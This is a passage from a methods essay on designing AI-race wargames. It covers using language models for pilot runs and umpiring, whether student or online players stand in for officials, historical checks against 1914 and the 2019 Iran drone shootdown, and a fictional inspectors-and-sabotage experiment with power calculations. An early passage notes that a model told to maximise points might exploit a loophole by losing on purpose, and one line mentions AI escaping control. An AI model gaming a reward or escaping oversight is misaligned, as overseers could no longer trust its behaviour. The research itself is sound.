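A fixed list of options can also leave out the moves that matter most for an agreement. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. An AI race game that offers only "pause" and "continue" would not let a player offer to pause on the condition that its rival also pauses and lets inspectors in.

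### Jobs that models can do now

A model's bias does less harm when the researcher can check its work. The clearest case is a pilot study, in which models play the game many times before people do. These trial runs can expose contradictory instructions, turns that nobody can complete, and options that no player has a reason to choose.

Pilot games with language models are especially good for finding broken incentives. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, for example, a player could earn more by losing narrowly on purpose. A model told to earn as many points as possible might have found this before the researchers paid anyone. If a model exploits a loophole in even one game, the loophole exists, however unlike a person the model is, but finding none in a thousand games doesn't prove that the rules are sound. It also helps to tell some models to win and others to avoid conflict. If both groups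 end up bombing data centres, the rules probably leave them little choice.

Models can assist umpires too. An article in War Room (2026) reports that a few seminars at the US Army War College have used them to speed up decisions about what happens after each move. In an experiment, the umpire should first give the model the same move 20 times and check whether the rulings agree. The model's input should not show which arm a game belongs to. Once a human umpire has approved a ruling, the software can store it and apply it whenever another team makes the same move in the same circumstances, which makes the games easier to compare.

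A model could also play the rival in a game with human teams, as ChatGPT did for Wolfe. Unlike a fixed script, it can respond to what a team does, and it costs less than a second team of experts. But every team's experience would depend partly on how the model plays, so the researcher should keep the model version and instructions the same across games and repeat some games with human opponents.

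Finally, Panda and Reddie suggest using models to search the hundreds of pages of notes that a wargame can produce, for example to find places where a team's stated reasons don't match its decision. Two people who don't know which treatment each team received should code a random sample of the same notes. If they agree with each other much more often than with the model, the model shouldn't be used to code the rest.

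## Who the players are and whether results carry over to real crises

A language model may differ from an official in ways that repeating the game will not reveal, and so may a student or a software engineer. Suppose teams of students play the board of an AI company, and those who read that a rival is a month behind skip more safety tests than those who read that it is a year behind. To apply this result to real boards, a researcher has to assume that directors would react as the students did, that incomplete rumours about a rival would have the same effect as a clear sentence in a briefing, that people would cancel a real test as readily as they tick a box, and that people behave in an afternoon classroom exercise as they would during a tense year inside a company.

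Political scientists who study external validity consider separately whether a result carries over to other people, treatments, outcomes and settings. They also want researchers to specify whom and what situation a result should apply to before judging it, because no experiment's results hold everywhere. Evidence can help answer whether American officials would react as the players did to news of a Chinese training run, but asking whether the game is realistic is too vague.

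How much a researcher can correct for an unrepresentative sample depends on the group the results are meant to describe. Suppose news about a rival raises the rate of skipped tests by 40 percentage points among engineers and 10 among lawyers. The average effect would be 34 points in a sample of 80% engineers and 20% lawyers, but 16 points on boards with the reverse mix. A researcher can reweight the sample to match the boards, but this works only if the lawyers who volunteered react like the lawyers who sit on boards. Reweighting is impossible if the study included no lawyers.

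### Do officials react like other people?

The most encouraging evidence for researchers who can't recruit officials comes from the political scientist Joshua Kertzer. He collected 26 studies that each ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Of the 162 treatment effects measured, 39 (24%) differed significantly between the two groups, and only 19 (12%) did after a correction for the false positives that so many tests produce.

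In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked this result. It held up in most of their tests, but few of the treatments had affected either group. They excluded 23 effects that were placebos, unrelated to politics or otherwise unsuitable. Of the remaining 139, only 28 were statistically significant among the public and 30 among elites. If both groups ignore a treatment, they will look alike even if they would have reacted differently had they taken it in. When a treatment did affect the public, elites reacted differently in 43% of cases, and when it affected elites, the public reacted differently in 63%.

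Those last two figures probably exaggerate the gap. Many of the elite samples were small, so chance will have inflated some of the significant effects found among elites, making them more likely to differ from the public's. Neither 12% nor 63% is a good estimate of how often officials and the public would respond differently in an AI race game that really engaged them.

Scholten and Zhirkov (2025) compare experts with the public more directly in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*. They gave the same survey to 147 US State Department employees, recruited through LinkedIn advertisements, and 985 members of the public. Each person saw six pairs of invented countries and chose the country in each pair against which military action was more justified.

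| Feature of the country | Effect on choosing it, public | Effect on choosing it, State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy instead of autocracy | −3 points | −16 points |
| US ally | −6 points | −21 points |
| High trade with the US | −1 point (not significant) | −8 points |
| Strong military instead of weak | +4 points | −2 points (not significant) |

Most effects had the same direction in both groups but were several times larger among the staff than among the public. Inattention could explain some of this gap. If four-fifths of the public had clicked at random and the rest had reacted like the staff, the effect of democracy among the public would have been about the 3 points observed. But inattention only shrinks an effect, so it can't explain why a strong military made the public more willing to attack and the staff, if anything, less willing. Education doesn't explain much either,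 since the effect of democracy was still only about 5 points among members of the public with a college degree.

An AI race game played by online recruits could show no effect where officials would have reacted strongly. It could also show an effect in the wrong direction when it tests something officials understand differently from recruits, such as a rival's military strength.

Other evidence supports Kertzer. Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found the three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. The setting was domestic, but how people use a temporary advantage is also a central question in an AI race.

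Crisis games themselves provide little evidence on whether experts and non-experts play differently, because SIGNAL and the expert games had such different rules. Lin-Greenberg suggests running games with both kinds of player, which would answer the question if everyone played the same game. Expertise probably matters most when a choice depends on what is feasible. Half of the players in the drone game had worked in air defence or drone operations, and they answered teammates' questions about tactics and equipment that a team of students would have had to guess at.

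| Players | Access | Cost | Most relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and former officials | Poor: they are few and busy, and must avoid revealing secrets | High, with months of recruiting and events in several cities | Sabotage, retaliation and treaties between states |
| Military officers | Better, through staff colleges and research centres | Moderate | What attacks are feasible, and what advice political leaders would get |
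| AI company staff | Uncertain: employers may object, and volunteers may care unusually about safety | High, because their time is expensive | Safety tests, security and decisions to release a model |
| Students | Good | Low | Trial runs, and choices that need little expertise |
| Online recruits | Very good: hundreds of people within days | Lowest per person | Simple choices in studies with many arms |

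Even the people in the first two rows may not make the decisions in a real crisis. Lin-Greenberg points out that elected leaders might weigh public opinion more heavily than officers do. Officers still matter because they write the plans that leaders choose from, so a researcher can study what the president's advisers would recommend without trying to predict what the president would decide.

### Chinese leaders and AI executives

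The Chinese leadership is especially hard to represent in a game about AI. In Western games, an American or a European usually plays China, as in most sessions of Intelligence Rising. Tecott lists the difficulty of representing an adversary's thinking among the main obstacles to external validity.

An American who plays China shows how Americans expect China to behave. That is useful for studying the American side of a race, because real American officials act on similar expectations, but it is poor evidence about whether Beijing would sabotage an American data centre. Researchers need Chinese players for that, and every available group has a drawback. Chinese students abroad are easy to find but may have unusual views. Retired officials and academics in China know the system better but may speak carefully to a foreign researcher. Comparing experimental arms can still be informative if this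 caution affects every arm equally, but not if the players refuse to order any attack in a recorded game.

Researchers can also test how much their ignorance of China affects a game's results. China specialists disagree about whether the leadership expects AI to transform military power or sees it mainly as an industrial technology. A researcher could write a briefing for each view and randomly assign one to each Chinese team. If inspectors reduce cheating under both briefings, the finding does not depend on which view is right, but if they reduce it under only one, the researcher knows to look for evidence of which view the leadership holds.

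The other group is the executives who control AI projects. There are so few of them that the race may depend on particular individuals, especially the least cautious, but a study of 300 AI engineers only estimates an average. Suppose five executives each independently have a 20% chance of skipping a safety test. There is then a 67% chance that at least one skips it. If four would never skip the test and the fifth always would, the average is still 20%, but someone is certain to skip it.

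Executives would probably also play differently from their staff. They have made careers of competing, may own a large share of the company, and know things about their models that aren't in any briefing. They have also taken public positions on AI safety, and might play a recorded game to look consistent with them. Former executives, board members and founders of smaller technology companies are closer substitutes than engineers, though none of them has had to decide whether to release a model that might be dangerous.

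Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can predict business decisions by playing the parts. For *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) had students act out real disputes with the names disguised, then compared their decisions with the real ones. Three of the disputes were commercial, including the American telephone company Alltel's attempt to take over its rival CenturyTel in 2001. The students reached the real outcome in 40% of the takeover games and in 75% and 59% of the games for the other two commercial disputes. That is a good record for people who had never run a company, but these disputes were over prices, investments and shares, and a mistake could not kill anyone.

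### What players think "decisive advantage" means

Military officers know roughly what a drone can do, but nobody has seen an AI that gives one country a "decisive advantage", so players have to decide for themselves what the phrase means. One may imagine a machine that can disable every missile submarine in the Chinese navy, while another imagines an economy that grows two percentage points faster. If the first player orders an attack and the second doesn't, they may have the same attitude to risk but be imagining different advantages.

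Random assignment still keeps the comparison between arms fair, but the researcher no longer knows what the treatment was. An ordinary comprehension question, such as "Which country is ahead?", won't help, because both players would get it right. Questions about consequences are more useful:

- How likely is it that the leading country could disable its rival's nuclear weapons within two years?
- If the rival doubled its spending today, how long would it need to catch up?
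- In your own words, what will the leader be able to do that it can't do now?

Researchers call such questions manipulation checks, because they test whether the treatment changed the intended belief. Guntermann and Lenz found manipulation checks for only 13 of their 139 effects. Players who answer before they decide may guess what the study is about, while those who answer afterward may report whatever beliefs justify their decision. Researchers can test whether the order matters by asking a random half of the teams before they decide and the rest afterward.

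Asking teams what they believe can change how a result looks. Suppose one briefing describes the advantage as brief and another describes it as lasting. With the "brief" version, 30% of teams think the loser could never recover, and 20% attack. With the "lasting" version, those figures are 50% and 26%. Attacks rise by only 6 points overall, but if the "lasting" briefing pushed no team's belief the other way, it changed the minds of just a fifth of the teams. If it also affected attacks only through this belief, attacks rose by 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 points among the teams it persuaded. This calculation would be wrong if the "lasting" briefing had also made the rival sound more hostile, because some teams might then have attacked for that reason.

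Dropping the teams that misunderstood would spoil the random assignment. If cautious people are slower to believe in a lasting advantage, dropping the unconvinced teams from one arm would leave that arm with bolder players. The researcher should compare all the teams as assigned and use the checks to interpret the difference.

A more concrete briefing could state that the leader's AI can break into most computer networks within an hour but can't locate submarines. The players would then agree about what they faced, but the result might apply only to that kind of AI. Using two or three concrete versions in each arm would show whether the details affect the result.

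Players get a short, clear briefing that they know is true. Real leaders are more likely to get an intercepted message and a surprising test score, with two intelligence agencies disagreeing about both. The briefing therefore probably affects players more than similar news would affect leaders in a real race. Researchers can test this by giving some teams the same facts in the form of a disputed intelligence report.

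### Invented deaths and shortened crises

Nobody dies when a player orders a strike, and Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and compressed timelines may lead players to take more risks than they would in a real crisis. This probably biases games towards escalation, especially for the worst acts, such as a nuclear attack or the bombing of a data centre in a city. Thomas Schelling, an economist who planned many government wargames, thought that people immersed in a scenario usually come to feel that it is real. He may have been right, but players who feel this way can still be less careful than they would be with a million real lives at stake.

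It is unclear whether wargames overstate or understate how readily real leaders would retaliate out of revenge. One colonel in the drone game announced that "the gloves are off" after reading that a crew had died, but he hadn't known the crew and would never meet their families. A real leader would also hear from angry voters. Players risk less by retaliating than real leaders do, but they may also want revenge less, and it is hard to know which difference matters more.

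Games also encourage players to act. Players have given up an afternoon, the organiser has asked them for a plan, and it would be dull to tell the rest of the room that they did nothing. Scenarios usually open with a crisis and leave out the many months in which rivals only watch each other. These features probably raise escalation too. Researchers can counteract them by including uneventful rounds, listing "wait" among the ordinary options and letting some games end without a crisis.

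Orders are also easier to give in a game than in a real crisis. A player can write "We sabotage the training run" in a few seconds. In reality, hackers might need months to get into the network, lawyers would object, and someone might leak the plan to a newspaper. Games therefore probably overstate how often states would carry out an attack, even if they accurately reflect how often leaders would want one. Designers could make games more realistic by requiring teams to name the official who approves the attack and answer a written legal objection before the order takes effect.

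Being watched, by contrast, probably makes players more cautious. People who work in AI may not want to skip a safety test while someone takes notes, even if they would skip it with a product launch a week away. A game could therefore exaggerate violence between states and understate corner-cutting by companies.

The effect of the short time limit is the hardest to judge. Lin-Greenberg's teams had 30 minutes. With more time, they might have calmed down, checked the facts or opened a private channel to the other side. But over several months, real governments also mobilise forces, collect grievances and make public promises that are hard to break. A researcher could test the effect by running half of the games in an afternoon and the other half by email over two weeks, although players in the longer games would still have other jobs and sleep normally, unlike officials in a real crisis.

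### The drone that Iran shot down in 2019

Real events occasionally resemble a wargame. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. The World, a public radio programme, later noted that the incident could have started a wider war, since the drone was prominent and expensive and relations had worsened after Donald Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran. Instead, the United States retaliated with a cyberattack. In the drone game, whose results Lin-Greenberg had published five months before the shootdown, none of the teams that lost a drone had recommended a strike. On the day of the shootdown, Lin-Greenberg (2019) argued in *Foreign Policy* that drones give leaders a way to de-escalate.

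The game matched the real case in the reasons given as well as the outcome. Trump said that nobody had been in the drone and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference", and the players had talked in much the same way. The real drone also cost about thirty times as much as the one in the game, so restraint was not limited to cheap aircraft.

Still, the match is weak evidence that the game works, because people who had never seen the game expected the same thing. Good Authority's *Yes, Iran shot down a U.S. drone* predicted that the incident probably wouldn't escalate, because earlier drone shootdowns hadn't. Suppose we start out 50% confident that the game is a good guide to such crises. If it is, restraint had a 95% chance. If it isn't, restraint still had, say, an 85% chance, based on the historical record. Seeing restraint should then raise our confidence in the game only to about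 53%.

The game's main finding was a comparison between losing a drone and losing a crewed plane, and the 2019 incident involved only a drone. Nobody knows what Trump would have done if the missile had hit a crewed plane instead. The nearest real comparison comes from 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October and a Russian jet in November. Russia ignored the first loss but launched air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels after the second. The World calls this a "grim A-B test", but the jet was also worth far more than the drone and was the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months. Lin-Greenberg also opens the academic paper on the game with these events, so they provide little independent support for its theory.

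The 2019 crisis matched the game in its outcome but not in what the advisers did. In a tweet that Lin-Greenberg cites, Trump said he had stopped a strike on Iran ten minutes before it was due to begin. The military planners in the game had proposed no strike over a downed drone, but their real counterparts had one ready. If the conversation in the White House had gone slightly differently, the strike would have gone ahead and the outcome would not have matched either.

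A single mismatch between the game and a real crisis wouldn't prove much either. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people aboard. The United States sent a large naval force to the region but launched no strike. In the game, all three teams that lost a crew ordered a strike. The difference is a good reason not to conclude from the game that losing a crew always leads to a strike, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that a strike is more likely when people have died.

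### Simulating the summer of 1914

Researchers can also simulate a past crisis and see whether players behave as the real leaders did. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes one of the most careful efforts. In 1961, Hermann and Hermann ran the Inter-Nation Simulation twice with students playing leaders of five of the countries involved.

1. Hermann and Hermann chose the people who had most influenced policy, whatever their rank. For France, they included Philippe Berthelot, a diplomat who effectively ran the foreign ministry while his superiors were away in Russia.
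2. They studied documents about these people to identify their personality traits, and used psychological tests to find students with similar ones.
3. They gave the students a disguised history of Europe, along with diplomatic messages from the real crisis.
4. After the runs, they compared the students' messages and perceptions with records from 1914.

Casting players by personality could allow AI games to represent a particular executive who will never agree to play. It needs good information about the person, though, and Hermann and Hermann considered their own list of traits tentative. They had not checked whether two people reading the same documents would identify the same traits.

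The disguise did not fully work, since some of the students and six of the nine people who carried messages between the teams saw a resemblance to 1914. One messenger seems to have mentioned it to several players near the end of a run. A player who recognises July 1914 knows how it ended, and may either work harder to prevent a war or assume one is inevitable. AI games have a similar problem, because a player who has read a famous forecast such as *AI 2027* may follow its plot.

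Hermann and Hermann warned that two runs could only illustrate the method. If the true probability of war in 1914 was 30%, the figure Thorson used as an example, even a perfect simulation would end without a war in both runs 49% of the time. A thousand runs would show how often the simulation produces a war, but July 1914 happened only once, so researchers couldn't check that rate against the real probability of war.

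Comparing many small patterns instead of one large outcome gives a researcher more evidence, but the results can depend on which data are included. Hermann and Hermann report that one finding from the 1914 documents was no longer statistically significant when another researcher added Serbia to the original five countries.

Later work tested whether the Inter-Nation Simulation gave consistent results. *Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction* (1969) compared 21 correlations from one series of runs with the same correlations from another series, and only two differed by 0.20 or more. Consistent play helps experimenters because it makes the effect of a treatment easier to detect. But a game whose rules reward aggression will also give consistent results, and those results will be wrong about how aggressive real states are.

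### Is a game better than no data?

Governments and companies will make decisions about AI races with or without wargames. Without them, they will rely on intuition, theory and historical analogies. Defenders of wargames can accept most of these criticisms and reply that the alternative is to have no data, but the fair comparison is with those other methods. Green's experiments are among the few that make this comparison. They covered eight real conflicts, and each forecaster chose from a short list of possible decisions.

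| Method | Share of forecasts that matched the real decision |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Students using their own judgement | 31% |
| Experts in game theory | 31% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 62% |

Role-playing predicted the outcome more accurately than game theorists did in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck only about one time in 256. When Green combined all the role-plays of each conflict into a single forecast, it was right for seven of the eight. These results are stronger evidence for games than any single match with history. They are also surprising, since 77 academics, students and practitioners whom Green surveyed had typically expected the game theorists to do best.

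The evidence is less reassuring for AI races. Only one of the eight conflicts was between states, a dispute over Euphrates water that brought Iraq and Syria close to war in 1975. Nine of the ten role-plays of that dispute (90%) matched the real decision, compared with six of the eight game theorists' forecasts (75%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. Students also understand what it means to run short of water or lose a pay rise, but nobody has that kind of understanding of superintelligence.

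Another weakness of the defenders' reply is that poor data can be worse than none if people trust them too much. Suppose a minister thinks a treaty on AI inspections is as likely to fail as to succeed. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth -3, so signing makes sense only if success is more than 75% likely, and the minister declines. Then a wargame's result favours the treaty, and games of this kind are right about such questions 65% of the time. A minister who knows this still declines, but one who believes the game is 95% reliable signs and loses 0.4 on average. Without the game, that minister would have declined and lost nothing.

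The reply is therefore a good reason to run games if the people using the results know roughly how reliable those results are. For AI races, nobody has a track record from which to calculate the results' reliability.

### Predicting a rate and predicting a direction

Lin-Greenberg warns that wargames are not predictive. Tecott thinks this kind of caution understates their value, because running a well-designed game many times should change our beliefs about the probable effect of one factor on another. Both could be right, because they are talking about different kinds of prediction.

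A wargame has to be more accurate to predict how often something will happen than to predict what makes it more likely. To support a prediction that 20% of AI races will end in sabotage, a game needs players, stakes, a scenario and time pressure that are all about right, or errors that cancel out. A game can be wrong in many ways and still support a prediction that sabotage is more likely when leaders expect a lasting advantage, as long as none of its errors reverses the effect.

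The size of an effect is harder to carry over from a game to real crises than its direction, even when the treatment works the same way in both. Suppose a belief in lasting advantage doubles the odds of an attack. If half of the teams in a game would attack anyway, attacks rise from 50% to 67%, but if only 2% of real crises would otherwise lead to an attack, they rise to just under 4%. The game would have measured the change in odds correctly, but its 17-point increase would greatly overstate the real increase of about 2 points.

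The direction of an effect can also fail to carry over. The public and the State Department staff seem to have reacted in opposite ways to a strong military, and SIGNAL found no effect of smaller nuclear weapons where a survey found a large one. A researcher can check for this by repeating the comparison in deliberately different conditions and testing how many of them show the predicted direction.

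Suppose a researcher runs the "lasting advantage" experiment with students, officers, AI staff and officials. For each group, the researcher calculates a one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the hypothesis if the treatment had no effect. In ascending order, the p-values are 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. To test whether the effect is in the predicted direction in at least one group, the researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, which gives 0.016. For at least two groups, the researcher multiplies the second by 3, which gives 0.03, and for at least three, the third by 2, which gives 0.06. For all four, the largest p-value stays at 0.20. At the usual 5% threshold, there is good evidence that the effect is in the predicted direction in at least two groups, but not quite enough for at least three.

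The test covers only the conditions the researcher included. If all four groups are American, a clean result in all of them is still weak evidence of how Beijing would act. If every game lasts an afternoon, the researcher learns nothing about a year-long crisis. It is therefore better to choose groups that seem likely to disagree than to add a fifth group that resembles the other four.

For some decisions, it is enough to know the direction of an effect. If two versions of a treaty cost the same and one includes inspectors, a government only needs to know whether inspectors reduce cheating. If the inspectors cost a billion dollars a year, or require revealing where the data centres are, the government also needs to know how much they reduce cheating.

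## Designing and sizing an AI race wargame: a worked example

A government considering paying for inspectors could commission a study like this one. Nobody has run it, and its countries, briefings and results are fictional. It would test whether teams are more likely to break a slowdown agreement, or sabotage a rival, when the first country to build powerful AI would keep its lead for a long time and when inspectors are bad at catching cheats.

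The idea about the lasting lead comes from Burdette and Demelash, and the idea about inspectors comes from Abraham and colleagues. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes winning worth more, and beyond some point a country gains by cheating even if it is certain that its rival complies. The model therefore predicts that good inspectors will prevent more cheating when the lead is brief than when it is lasting. To test this, the researcher varies the length of the lead and the quality of the inspectors in a two-by-two design, which gives four versions of the game.

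Each team has five players: a president, a defence minister, an intelligence chief, a technology minister and the head of the national AI company. They govern a country called Aster. The organisers script every move of its rival, Birch, so this is a 1.5-sided game.

### What the teams read

Every team reads that both countries expect to complete, within eighteen months, an AI system that can do the work of most scientists and engineers. The country that is ahead will grow faster and be able to break into most of the other's computer networks, but it won't be able to disable the other's nuclear weapons. This gives all players roughly the same idea of what a lead is worth while it lasts. Two short passages then differ between versions.

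| Fact | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| How long the lead lasts | "Our experts expect the first country to complete the system to stay ahead for about twenty years." | "Our experts expect the first country to complete the system to stay ahead for about six months." |
| How good the inspectors are | "Neutral inspectors visit data centres in both countries. In trials, they found one in ten secret training runs within a month." | "Neutral inspectors visit data centres in both countries. In trials, they found nine in ten secret training runs within a month." |

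Only the length of time or the number of runs changes. The passage about inspectors still tells a team how likely Birch and Aster each are to get away with cheating. If teams with weak inspectors cheat more, the researcher won't know whether they were afraid of Birch or saw an opportunity. A later study could separate these motives by making inspectors good in one country and bad in the other.

Teams read about the lead before their first move but don't read about the inspectors until their second, so the inspectors can't influence the first move. If teams that will later get weak inspectors make different first moves from the other teams, the cause is either chance or a mistake in how the organisers ran the game.

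### The three moves

Letchford and colleagues found that some SIGNAL players made poor choices in the first round that affected the rest of their game, so they added a practice round and reset the board afterwards. In this design, each team first practices for fifteen minutes on a fishing dispute, using the same forms as in the real game. The team's choice in the dispute also gives the researcher a rough measure of its temperament before it has read either treatment.

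1. The team divides 100 units of computing power between speed and safety. Moving ten units from safety to speed brings completion forward by two weeks, and raises the risk of an accident that would harm both countries by two percentage points.
2. Aster and Birch have signed an agreement not to train any AI above a certain size for twelve months, and either can leave with thirty days' notice. The company head learns that engineers could secretly run a larger training run in an undeclared data centre. The team can comply, give notice, order the secret run or write a plan of its own.
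3. Ten days later, intelligence officers report that Birch is three months ahead. The team chooses up to three responses, writes a plan and hands it in. It then receives a message from Birch and can revise the plan.

All teams start the second move as members of the agreement. If they could refuse to sign, a lasting lead might discourage the more aggressive teams from joining. Comparing breaches among the teams that signed would then mean comparing different kinds of team.

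The report in the third move attributes Birch's lead to a more efficient training method, which the agreement allows. If Birch had cheated, a team might sabotage it as punishment, but the study is about sabotage as prevention. The gap is ten days because inspectors need up to a month to find a secret run, so every team can get the same report whatever it did in the second move.

In each version, half of the teams get a message from Birch threatening to treat any interference with its data centres as an attack and respond in kind. The other half get an equally long message from Birch about the date of trade talks. Some teams will change their plans simply because they have a second chance to think, and the teams that get the trade message show how many.

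Teams don't know how many moves there will be, so they can't plan to betray each other on the last one. The menu for the third move has six peaceful responses, six hostile ones and a blank line. "Wait" comes first because, as League and Dawson warn, players in games have a strong bias toward action. The hostile responses include the methods listed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025): poisoning training data, interfering with a data centre's power supply or with chip manufacturing, and striking the data centre itself. The same paper notes that most historical sabotage took place in wartime, which is a good reason not to make sabotage look like the obvious choice in a peacetime scenario.

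### Measuring breach, sabotage and escalation

The researcher defines four outcomes before anyone plays:

- Breach: the team orders a training run above the limit while the agreement still binds it.
- Sabotage: the plan that the team hands in before reading Birch's message includes step 3 or higher on the scale below.
- Highest step: the most severe action in that same plan.
- Safety effort: the units that the team gives to safety in the first move.

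Giving notice of withdrawal doesn't count as a breach, but the researcher has to report withdrawals alongside breaches, because good inspectors might persuade would-be cheats to leave openly instead. Breaches would then fall, and a reader who looked only at breaches would call the inspectors a success even though the slowdown had collapsed.

| Step | Most severe action the team orders |
|---|---|
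| 0 | Nothing hostile: waiting, talks, an offer of more inspections |
| 1 | Open pressure, such as sanctions or a public accusation |
| 2 | Spying on the AI project without damaging it |
| 3 | Secretly corrupting data or slowing a training run |
| 4 | Secretly damaging equipment, power supplies or chip factories |
| 5 | An armed attack on an AI facility |
| 6 | An armed attack on targets outside the AI project |
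| 7 | Use of a nuclear weapon |

The escalation ladder comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose work Rivera and colleagues also drew on. The order of the AI steps roughly follows Hendrycks and colleagues, who start with espionage, continue with covert sabotage by insiders or hackers, and end with hostilities that reach beyond the AI project. Some of the order is debatable, since a government might resent sanctions more than spying. The researcher could ask twenty officials who won't take part in the game to rank the steps, and merge any two whose order they can't agree on.

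The step numbers are ranks, so averaging them can be misleading. If half of the teams impose sanctions (step 1) and half bomb a data centre (step 5), the average is 3, the same as if every team had quietly corrupted a training run (step 3). Reporting how many teams reached each step is better.

Other scoring methods have their own problems. Lamparth and colleagues counted a team's aggressive actions and subtracted its de-escalatory ones. On that measure, a team that orders a missile strike and asks for talks scores zero, the same as a team that does nothing. CSIS asked players to rate from 1 to 6 how far their response might escalate the conflict, which measures what they expect from the rival rather than how severe their own action is. In Lin-Greenberg's survey of officers, the scale stopped at a limited airstrike on one missile site, so officers who wanted a larger attack could not say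 so.

A conflict can also widen without becoming more intense. Lin-Greenberg distinguishes between the two, but a single ladder measures only intensity. A team that hacks one data centre in Birch reaches step 3, and so does a team that also hacks data centres in four allied countries. The researcher should therefore also count the countries each team targets.

#### Two coders who don't know the version

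Some teams will write plans that fit no option on the menu, such as "make sure their next training run disappoints them". An assistant removes phrases that could reveal which version the team played, such as "since the inspectors will miss it". Two coders who don't know the version then independently assign each plan a step. The coders also guess which version each team played, and if they are right much more than a quarter of the time, the blinding has failed.

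The percentage of plans on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose they agree on 90% about whether a plan contains sabotage, and each finds sabotage in 30% of plans. Two people who picked 30% of the plans at random would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.90 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.76

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.76 is fairly good. But if each coder found sabotage in only 5% of plans, they would agree on 90.5% of plans by chance. Agreement of 90% would then be slightly worse than chance, and the coders would not have agreed on any case of sabotage. The researcher should test the coding rules on pilot games and rewrite them if kappa is low. In the main study, a third coder can settle disagreements.

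#### Did the teams believe the briefing?

After reading each passage, every player privately answers a factual question, such as how many secret runs out of ten the inspectors find. Anyone who gets it wrong reads the passage again.

As a manipulation check, each player also privately estimates how long the second country would actually need to catch up. Officials may well doubt the briefing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss a decisive AI advantage as science fiction because they have never experienced one. This could make preventive war less likely, but it could also make states underestimate the danger of an AI that escapes control. If the two versions produce nearly the same estimates, a null result shows that the briefing failed to persuade players and provides little evidence about how a lasting lead affects them.

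### How many teams does the study need?

The researcher wants to be able to detect a rise in breaches from 40% to 60%. With a two-sided 5% test, a fact that has no effect will produce a false alarm one time in twenty. With 80% power, the study will find a real effect of this size four times out of five. The number of teams needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

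where p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for a 5% test and 80% power. Here that is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04, or about 95 teams per arm. The study needs 190 teams, or 950 people.

The same 190 teams can test the effects of both facts. Half of them read about a lasting lead and half about a brief one, and each half contains equal numbers of teams with good and bad inspectors. Dropping the inspectors from the study would not reduce the number of teams needed. Rounding up to 48 teams in each of the four versions gives 192 teams and 960 people.

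| Breach rates in the two arms | Teams needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 35% and 65% | 80 | 400 |
| 40% and 60% | 190 | 950 |
| 45% and 55% | 778 | 3,890 |
| 5% and 15% | 276 | 1,380 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of teams needed. The last row applies to rare outcomes such as armed attack, where detecting even a tripling of the rate requires 276 teams.

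It is much harder to learn whether good inspectors help more when the lead is brief. This is an interaction, a difference between two differences. The researcher estimates the effect of inspectors once among the teams with a brief lead and once among those with a lasting lead. Each estimate uses only half of the teams, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction of 20 points therefore takes about four times as many teams as detecting a main effect of that size, which comes to 760 teams, or 3,800 people. With 192 teams, the study could reliably detect only interactions of about 40 points or more.

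The test of Birch's threat is also weak. If 40% of the teams plan sabotage, only 77 teams could call it off, and the threat would have to change the share that call it off by about 32 percentage points to be detectable. Looking at these teams alone is fair because they made their plans before the message arrived.

#### Why 960 people are not 960 observations

Even when teammates answer privately after the game, their answers will resemble each other because they heard the same arguments. The usual correction divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of the team and ρ is how alike teammates' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical).

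With teams of five and ρ = 0.1, 960 people provide as much information as about 686 independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, they provide as much as 320. For the team's plan, ρ is 1 by definition, so 960 people provide only 192 independent observations. If the researcher entered that plan five times, once for each player, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 38% of the time.

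It would still be useful to have players write down, before each discussion, what they would do alone. If these private answers were nearly independent, 960 of them could reveal an effect of about 9 points. However, they would measure only individual preferences, which may be strengthened or canceled when people argue their way to a government's decision. Schechter and colleagues likewise warn that players' individual motives can explain a game's outcome only after the researcher has grouped them by team.

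Teams can also resemble each other because they attended the same event, so each event should host four teams in separate rooms, one for each version, with facilitators rotating between versions. This avoids the problem CSIS had with one room per arm.

#### Reading a result

Suppose the study produces the following breaches:

| | Good inspectors | Bad inspectors | All teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief lead | 12 of 48 (25%) | 26 of 48 (54%) | 38 of 96 (40%) |
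| Lasting lead | 24 of 48 (50%) | 30 of 48 (63%) | 54 of 96 (56%) |
| All teams | 36 of 96 (38%) | 56 of 96 (58%) | |

A lasting lead raised breaches by 17 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 31), and bad inspectors raised them by 21 points (7 to 35). This is good evidence that both matter in this game, but the intervals are too wide for a government to tell whether better inspectors would prevent many breaches or only a few.

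Good inspectors seem to have prevented more breaches when the lead was brief (29 points) than when it was lasting (12.5 points), as Abraham and colleagues' model predicts. But the interval for the 17-point gap runs from −10 to 44, so the data are also compatible with no interaction, or with a modest one in the opposite direction. We therefore can't conclude that inspectors become ineffective when the stakes are high.

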